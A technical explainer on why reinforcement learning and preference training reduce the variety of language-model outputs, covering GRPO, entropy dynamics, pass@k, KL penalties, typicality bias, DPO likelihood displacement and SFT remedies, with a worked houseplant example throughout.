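In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few responses. GRPO, for example, might sample eight responses to a prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect.

In a group with both correct and incorrect answers, the advantages sum to zero, so a correct answer missing from the group keeps its old logit. The logits of the sampled correct answers rise, so the missing answer becomes less likely relative to them. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from 66% of groups of eight, and one with a probability of 1% is missing from 92%. Once an answer becomes rare, training seldom reinforces it.

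Training can also converge on the less likely answer by chance. If that answer is sampled unusually often early on, it can become the more likely one, and the factor pᵢ then favors it. This may be why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs converged on "2" although the base model gave "1" a higher probability.

### Dividing rewards by probability

The fix in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the factor pᵢ. Each logit then changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢR, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. In the houseplant example R is 2, so at first the logit for "Too much water" doesn't change (1 − 0.50 × 2 = 0), the logit for "Too little light" rises at a rate of 0.4, and the logits for the two wrong answers fall at rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The changes shrink to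 zero as the probabilities of the two correct answers approach 50% each.

The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. One test used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With ordinary GRPO, the model reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time. With scaled rewards, it kept visiting both about equally often.

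A harder test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes hypotheses to fit some data and every valid hypothesis is known. The researchers trained Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and measured what share of the valid hypotheses it could produce.

| Task | GRPO | With scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

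These are large gains, but the method depends on knowing which responses count as the same outcome. If every response in a group counts as different, they all have the same frequency and the scaling has no effect. If outcomes are final answers to a mathematics problem, the model can still end up with only one way of reaching each answer. In the grid test, the model narrowed to a few paths per destination.

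Making probability proportional to reward also works better with right-or-wrong scores than with graded ones. With the rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 from the earlier example, the four houseplant answers would end up at 25%, 25%, 28% and 22%, so the model would name spider mites as the cause nearly as often as overwatering.

### Why entropy falls

The same algebra explains why entropy usually declines during reinforcement learning. A small change Δz in the logits changes each probability by pᵢ(Δzᵢ − mean Δz). Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

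ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance weights each answer by its probability. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of answers that were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, apply this to two kinds of update. Under the natural policy gradient, Δz is proportional to the advantage, so entropy falls in proportion to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Under the ordinary gradient, the advantage in that covariance is multiplied by the answer's probability.

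In the example above, where the two common answers are correct, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.21, so entropy falls. If only "Spider mites" were correct, the covariance would be −0.09 and entropy would rise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, derives the same condition for rising entropy. Falling entropy is therefore a sign that the answers the model already favors are mostly right. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found higher covariance on easier prompts.

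They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two-thirds of training added less than 7% of the improvement. A simple formula fitted the relation between accuracy R and average entropy per token H:

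R = b − a exp(H)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model has per token, and accuracy rises linearly as it falls toward 1. The predicted ceiling, at zero entropy, is b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

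Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal. Later, *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derived a formula of the same form, but only for a target model that is always right and a particular learning-rate schedule. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limits PPO and GRPO place on each update also affect entropy. Adjusting those limits can prevent entropy from collapsing, so its decline isn't purely a consequence of improving accuracy.

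Studies also disagree on how well covariance predicts changes in entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints of 11 training runs and found that covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and the size of the change with an R² of 0.94. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy changes from one training step to the next, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. The different time scales may also matter, since noise in single steps can average out over the many steps between checkpoints. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticizes Cui and colleagues' estimate for treating different states as equivalent.

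The best evidence that low entropy limits learning comes from experiments that change entropy. Cui and colleagues restrained updates to the tokens with the highest covariance, either by blocking some of those updates (Clip-Cov) or by adding a KL penalty (KL-Cov). verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, reports average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov, and the 7B model scored 38.6%, 40.4% and 40.6%. KL-Cov, the most accurate method at both sizes, also kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO's plateau. The fitted curve therefore describes training without such interventions, and its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

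### Solving a problem once in k attempts

Lower entropy makes a model more consistent, but it can also make repeated attempts fail in the same way. This shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the easy one 50% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. After training, it might solve the easy one 99% of the time and never solve the hard one.

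| k | Base, easy | Base, hard | Base, average | Tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 9.8% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14.3% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 33.7% | 66.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 100% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The tuned model is far better for someone who wants one answer. The base model overtakes it at three attempts and is far ahead at 64, but this helps only if there is a way to recognize the correct answer.

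In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) to versions of the same models trained by RLVR. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already been through some post-training. All models had the same sampling settings and got either the prompts used in RLVR training or the benchmark's default prompts, with no worked examples.

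The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

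Given enough attempts, a model may guess the right number with faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses don't explain the results, although these samples are small.

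Lower entropy doesn't fully explain why the trained model has a lower pass@k than the base model. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether they are good or bad, so it can't restore the particular solutions that training suppressed.

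Changing the algorithm made little difference. For each of the six tested, the trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training it to imitate R1's long solutions, beat its base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while distillation can teach them new ones.

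### Sharpening and new abilities

People often call this view "sharpening", but the word can mean that training concentrates probability on *correct* responses the base model already produces, or on responses to which it already assigns *high probability*, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a plant has spider mites and the base model gives that diagnosis a probability of 5%. Squaring the base model's probabilities and rescaling them cuts this to 0.7%, whereas a reward for correctness raises it.

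*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested the second idea by training models with the same reinforcement-learning method but two different rewards. The task reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the sharpening reward was the log-probability that the starting model gave to the response. With the sharpening reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at its best checkpoint, but 19.6% by the end of training. With the task reward, it scored 66.8% at its best checkpoint and 66.9% at the end.

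The collapse happened because every additional token lowers a response's log-probability, so the most likely responses are very short. When Mittal and colleagues removed this bias by fixing the response length, sharpening finished at 60.0%. On harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the task reward worked clearly better than sharpening, and sharpening by altered sampling alone did worse than ordinary sampling.

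These results show that a model gains something from the task reward that it can't get just by becoming more confident. They are still consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that the reward selects correct solutions from those the base model can already produce. But the task reward also raised pass@k at several values of k on the competition problems, which does conflict with that claim. However, all the starting models were instruction-tuned, and earlier post-training may already have narrowed their outputs, so some of the gain could come from recovering solutions that the original base model would have found.

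The length of training may also matter. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 kept falling as training went on, whereas Mittal and colleagues saw their gains after 1,000 steps. Yue and colleagues' pass@k improved slightly when they sampled 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8. They left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale could overtake the base model. Their conclusion concerns openly available models and recipes from 2025 or earlier, not reinforcement learning in general.

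Pass@k also can't establish that a model is unable to solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row more than half the time, and even 1,024 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve nearly every problem. The claim that a base model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

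That matters most for long solutions, where a base model may be able to do each step but almost never gets them all right in one attempt. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so even with 1,024 attempts it has less than a 1% chance of solving it once. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time.

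I think this is where the two sides partly talk past each other.

When a trained model combines familiar steps to solve problems it previously could not, whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether one counts steps or solved problems. A curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems is a natural way to attempt this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Convincing evidence would be problems that the trained model solves regularly but the base model fails in thousands of attempts, with the reasoning checked as well as the answers.

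### What imitation and reinforcement forget

Training on one task can also damage a model's performance on others. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how imitation can do this in their model of an old and a new behavior. Let w be the weight on the old behavior. If the two never produce the same output, the loss on examples of the new behavior is

−log(1 − w) + a term that doesn't depend on w

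The first term is 0.92 when w is 0.6, 0.11 when w is 0.1 and zero when w is zero. The best w is therefore zero, even if the model had learned the old behavior perfectly. Mixing in old examples fixes this. If they make up 10% of the data, the best w is 0.1.

Training with reverse KL barely disturbs the old behavior when the new behavior is very different from it, because the interference shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. But the target already includes the old behavior, which also helps preserve it.

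Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT without giving reinforcement learning the help of a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while SFT damaged them.

To find out why, they compared four methods on the science task. Two trained the model on its own responses and two on outside examples, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own responses caused less forgetting, and negative examples made little difference. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement learning had. Forgetting depended on how far the training data lay from the model's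 existing behavior.

They also built a small image-classification task where they could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. The R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting comes from this task. For the language models, it was 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy gradients end at the correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof treats training as repeatedly discarding wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest, which preserves the ratio between correct answers. Ordinary gradient steps don't preserve that ratio, so the model in the houseplant table can still drift toward "Too much water". At 99% accuracy, it is 0.31 nats from the base model, while the closest distribution with that accuracy is 0.18 nats away. SFT on examples that all say "Too little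 light" would end 1.20 nats away. Reinforcement learning can therefore stay relatively close to the base model and still lose variety among correct answers.

### Penalties that protect rare answers

*The Choice of Divergence* proposes a penalty based on forward KL or on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure derived from KL. The method draws samples from the initial model and penalizes the trained model for giving them low probability, which discourages it from losing its old behavior. In experiments on mathematics and on writing database queries, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k and prevented forgetting in other domains.

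With rewards of 0 and 1, forward and reverse KL penalties both have targets that preserve the ratio between correct answers, so the targets alone can't explain the benefit. The gradients suggest a better explanation. For an answer with probability p and reference probability q, the two penalties push its logit at these rates:

- Reverse KL: −βp[log(p/q) − KL(π‖π_ref)]
- Forward KL: β(q − p)

The reverse penalty's push on an answer contains the factor p, so it almost vanishes when the answer becomes rare. Suppose "Too little light" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.001 and "Too much water" has nearly all the remaining probability. The reverse penalty pushes "Too little light" back up with a strength of 0.006β. The forward penalty pushes it up with a strength of 0.299β, nearly 50 times as hard.

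*The Choice of Divergence* also claims that reverse KL speeds up the narrowing. This is hard to reconcile with a gradient that points back toward the reference model, but Yue and colleagues found something similar when they added a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, and pass@128 was much lower.

The implementation of the penalty may be part of the reason. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that several common implementations estimate the KL divergence correctly but give the wrong gradient. One puts the log ratio log(π/π_ref) directly into the loss, where its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. GRPO's usual version multiplies each sampled token's gradient by π_ref/π. On average, this gives the gradient of forward KL for each token rather than reverse KL for the whole response. An answer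 the model has dropped would get a large correction, but the samples come from the current model, so that answer is rarely sampled and the correction is rarely applied.

Subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, this version was stable and outperformed the others on both mathematics and college-level science questions.

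## How training data reduce variety

Preference data can narrow a model's output even if training meets its objective exactly. People who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward model learns to score it higher. The example responses used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also narrow output if they lack variety, because the model learns to imitate them.

### A reward for familiar text

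Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the preference for familiar text typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Their model of the learned reward is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's log-probability serves as a measure of familiarity. Substituting this reward into the exponential tilt gives

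π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_true(y)/β) exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

If all four houseplant answers are equally good and α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. The probability of "Too much water" rises from 0.50 to about 0.68, and that of "Spider mites" falls from 0.05 to 0.007.

Without the bias, equally good answers keep their reference ratio at every β. The bias changes the ratio between "Too much water" and "Too little light" from 5:3 to 25:9. Because it acts as a tiebreaker between equally good answers, it should matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks with many good responses.

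Typicality bias can also keep a better answer from becoming the more likely one. Suppose "Poor soil" has a true reward 0.1 higher than "Too much water" but a log-probability 1.20 lower. Without the bias, "Poor soil" would become more likely once β was small enough. The bias lowers its reward by 1.20α relative to "Too much water". If α is more than 0.083, this reduction exceeds the 0.1 advantage, and "Too much water" remains more likely at every β.

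### Estimating the strength of the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. A logistic regression gave α = 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both ±0.07.

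An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* gives the effect as a change in probability. A response's chance of getting the higher rating increases by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in likelihood goes from one standard deviation below zero to one above. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting statistically for correctness gave estimates of α of 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters favor likely text, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two equally correct responses can differ in quality, and the clearer one may well be more likely under a base model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Part of α may therefore reflect real quality. Length may also contribute to α, since the regression adjusts only for correctness.

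The estimate is even harder to apply to a real model, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would raise the probability of "Too much water" to 97%. But if all responses are T tokens long, the exponent should be 1 + α/(βT). At 200 tokens, that is 1.03 when β is 0.1 and 3.9 when β is 0.001. The bias could therefore sharpen the target strongly when answers are short or the KL penalty is weak, but much less otherwise. Zhang and colleagues say it plays a central role in mode collapse, but the size of α alone can't establish that.

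The appendix also reports how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. This test didn't match responses on correctness, and the labels in one dataset came from GPT-4.

AI judges may also have a typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that they favor text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing when judging. Post-training therefore probably adds little to any bias a judge already had.

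### One reward for people who disagree

Preference training can remove an answer that many people like, even if no one is biased toward familiar text. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer about yellow leaves and 40% prefer a detailed one. A reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. The two scores must differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to predict the 60% win rate.

If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of the short answer under the target are exp(0.405/β). At β = 1, the model gives the short answer 60% of the time, matching the population. At β = 0.1 the share rises to 98.3%, and at β = 0.01 the detailed answer essentially never appears. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the reward model already matches the population's 60/40 split exactly.

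Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF with a single reward amplified majority preferences until they almost completely dominated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes another earlier result, that training on judgments from raters with different criteria implicitly uses the Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. The score can't distinguish a response that everyone mildly likes from one that some raters love and others hate.

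### Probability that goes to the wrong response

DPO can also move probability to responses that nobody preferred, because it often makes the preferred response less likely along with the rejected one. The lost probability must go to responses that weren't part of that comparison. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

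In experiments with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, DPO made the preferred answer less likely. Each model first had one round of SFT on the preferred one-word answers, then DPO training on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These drops are the largest during training, averaged over ten prompts, so the final probabilities may have been higher.

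A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's vector and the hidden state, a list of numbers representing the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This subtraction cancels much of what the two tokens have in common.

For example, let the first number in each vector stand for how strongly a word denies something and the second for how ordinary it is as a reply. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points toward "Yes". One step in that direction has these effects:

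| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +2 | 0.46 |
| Never | 0.05 | −2 | 0.004 |

The probability ratio of "No" to "Never" rises from 17 to 126, so the DPO loss falls, but more than a third of the probability of "No" moves to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states across each response. The similarity score for the pair is H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ is the sum for the preferred response and H⁻ is the sum for the rejected one. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement.

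They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred responses, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Displacement doesn't have to reduce variety, but it can end in complete collapse. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving. On 600 new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when asked to write, it did little but repeat the fragment "textt". Of the probability that other tokens lost, 89% had moved to that one token.

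Li and colleagues found that training shifted the hidden states for good and bad responses in nearly the same direction. In the four collapsing runs where they measured the effect on scores, this shift lowered the scores of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. The shift therefore has little effect on a loss that depends on the gap. When they added the shift to the hidden states of a base model that had not been through this training, it recreated the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

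The same collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models when they were trained with an objective that scores responses by average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Standard DPO produced a similar shift without collapse, even with three times as much training. The result is a reason not to judge preference training by ranking accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that standard DPO usually causes collapse.

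### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

To find out which stage of post-training reduces variety, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They consist of the base model and three lines of descendants:

- **Think**, the reasoning line, has three checkpoints. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million responses with written-out reasoning, all generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
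- **Instruct** also has three checkpoints and goes through the same stages. Its SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from a broader range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** has six checkpoints, each made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks covered summarization, programming, reasoning, instruction following, stories, and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before the final answer. They again measured semantic variety by the distance between embeddings. The table shows how it changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

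| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two lines with SFT end with nearly the same variety but lose it at different stages. DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly, probably because little was left after SFT. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects that don't show in the averages. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. This fits the tendency of reward training to favor whichever correct solution is already most common.

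RL-Zero kept its variety but performed worse than Think and Instruct. Its models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, while the final Think model solved 93% and Instruct solved 80%. An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's to the base model's only about half the time. Much of what RL-Zero preserved was the base model's ordinary behavior, including its mistakes.

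### Suppressed reasoning and correct answers

The reasoning format might itself make answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so that the Think models answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on geometry problems, but semantic variety stayed about the same on most tasks. Responses became slightly more varied for stories (the average distance rose by 0.046) and for prompts with strict formatting rules (by 0.025).

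The narrowing therefore seems to be in the weights and doesn't depend on the models writing out their reasoning. But training on reasoning could still have caused it. The models had also never learned to work with an empty reasoning section, so their behavior in this test may be unusual.

Karouzos and colleagues go too far in concluding that changes at inference time alone can't address the collapse. They tested only one such change, and Zhang and colleagues report recovering about two-thirds of a base model's diversity by asking a model for several answers and the probability of each.

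A model can also lose variety by making fewer mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured the average distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if the distance fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, they would attribute 60% of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to removing wrong ones.

| Task | Share of loss due to narrowing among correct answers |
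|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Mode collapse is thus partly a desirable removal of errors, to an extent that depends heavily on the task. The programming figures also depend on the metric. Think's correct HumanEval solutions look quite uniform by a measure of code structure, although the more varied base-model solutions used for comparison come from a different benchmark, MBPP.

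Losing variety among correct answers also makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. With 16 answers, this voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93% of the time. The comparison is fairer on algebra problems, where RL-Zero and Think with its reasoning suppressed were each right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7.

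### What the Olmo comparison can't separate

The Instruct line starts its SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety, and Instruct's SFT recovers some of it. The 38% in the table is the net loss after both rounds of SFT. We don't know how much variety Instruct's data would have removed from the base model.

The two SFT datasets also differ in several ways, including the number of source models, the presence of reasoning and the kinds of tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that using only two source models caused the steep loss in the Think line. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models that differed only in the number of sources. They also studied only one model family at one size, and used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Sampling the base model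 at 1.0 would probably have made its outputs more varied and the measured losses larger.

The study is therefore good evidence that models trained with the same sequence of methods can lose variety at different stages, but weaker evidence about which property of the data is responsible.

### Is RLHF to blame?

An early discussion on the forum LessWrong blamed RLHF for mode collapse. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge challenged this in the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, did not have lower entropy than text-davinci-002, which had gone through supervised tuning. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF because the training data were not public and may also have differed. The post also measured entropy over tokens, whereas Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning.

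Later studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes a study in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes another in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Yet SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both of Olmo 3's supervised lines. These findings are compatible if each stage's effect depends on its data and on how much variety is left when it begins.

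Researchers can sometimes trace a stock output to particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They had models of different sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and an AI judge labeled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes. The variety of the stories, measured by the entropy of these labels, increased with model size among base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families but generally decreased with size among instruction-tuned models.

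In one set of training runs, models produced less varied stories when they fitted the SFT data more closely or were trained on more SFT examples. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which may explain why they lose more variety. We would expect these results if SFT works as intended and the examples themselves lack variety.

### Preserving the choice of topic

Springer and colleagues propose to let SFT change how a model responds without changing which ideas it chooses. They write the probability of a response y as a sum over possible meanings z:

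P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

R is the probability of choosing a meaning, such as a story about a departure, and Q is the probability of expressing it in particular words. Ordinary SFT copies both from its examples. If 90% of the examples about yellow leaves blame watering, the trained model will too. The proposed method, annotation-anchored training, keeps R from pretraining and learns only Q from the examples:

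1. During pretraining, put a short annotation before each document, listing such things as its topic, domain and main action.
2. During SFT, put an annotation before each example response, but compute the loss only on the response. The model learns to write a response that fits the annotation, with no direct pressure to change which annotations it produces.
3. At inference, let the model generate an annotation and then a response to match.

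On the story test, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its tuned version. Anchored models also kept more variety than ordinary SFT models on three other benchmarks.

The main drawback is that the annotations must be present during pretraining, so developers can't simply apply the method to an existing model. Even if the loss skips the annotations, training on the responses can still change which annotations the model produces, because the same weights generate both. Preserving the old choice of meanings also isn't always desirable. It makes sense for stories, but if a base model often gives the wrong cause for yellow leaves, better examples ought to change that.

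### Matching the variety of a population

A simpler remedy is to fine-tune on responses from the people whose variety the model should reproduce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures success by the collision ratio R, the chance that two of the model's responses match divided by the chance that two of the population's do. A ratio of 1 means the model's responses are as varied as the population's, 2 means the model has half as many effective choices, and below 1 means its responses are too varied.

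Suppose the causes of yellow leaves occur with the houseplant base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Two answers drawn at these rates match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. The tuned model's probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 give a match probability of 0.664, so R is 0.664/0.365 = 1.8. A model that gave each answer 25% of the time would be too varied, with a match probability of 0.25 and an R of 0.68.

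Fitting the population's distribution closely enough guarantees the right match probability. Write p for the population's distribution, q for the model's and C for the chance of a match. A match is an event involving a pair of responses, so its probabilities under p and q can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence between pairs is twice that between single responses, so the factors cancel:

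|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the houseplant example, KL(p‖q) is 0.25 nats, so the match probabilities can differ by at most 0.50. They differ by 0.30. SFT minimizes the same forward KL, KL(p‖q), so SFT on enough representative data should bring R toward 1.

With too little data, the error can go either way. Let b be the difference between the average trained model's probabilities and the population's. Averaged over training runs, the model's match probability exceeds the population's by

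variance between runs + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

The variance and the squared error can only increase the chance of a match. The last term is negative if the model puts too little probability on the population's common answers, and it can be larger in size than the other two combined. For the model that gives each answer 25% of the time, with no variance between runs, the sum is 0 + 0.115 − 0.230 = −0.115.

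The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen3.5, on responses to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1 on every survey.

They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, comparing programs by their structure. Before fine-tuning, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were less varied than people and others were more varied. Fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

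More SFT data made the models in this study more varied if they had started out too narrow, but it made Springer and colleagues' models less varied. Both results make sense if SFT moves a model's variety toward that of its training examples.

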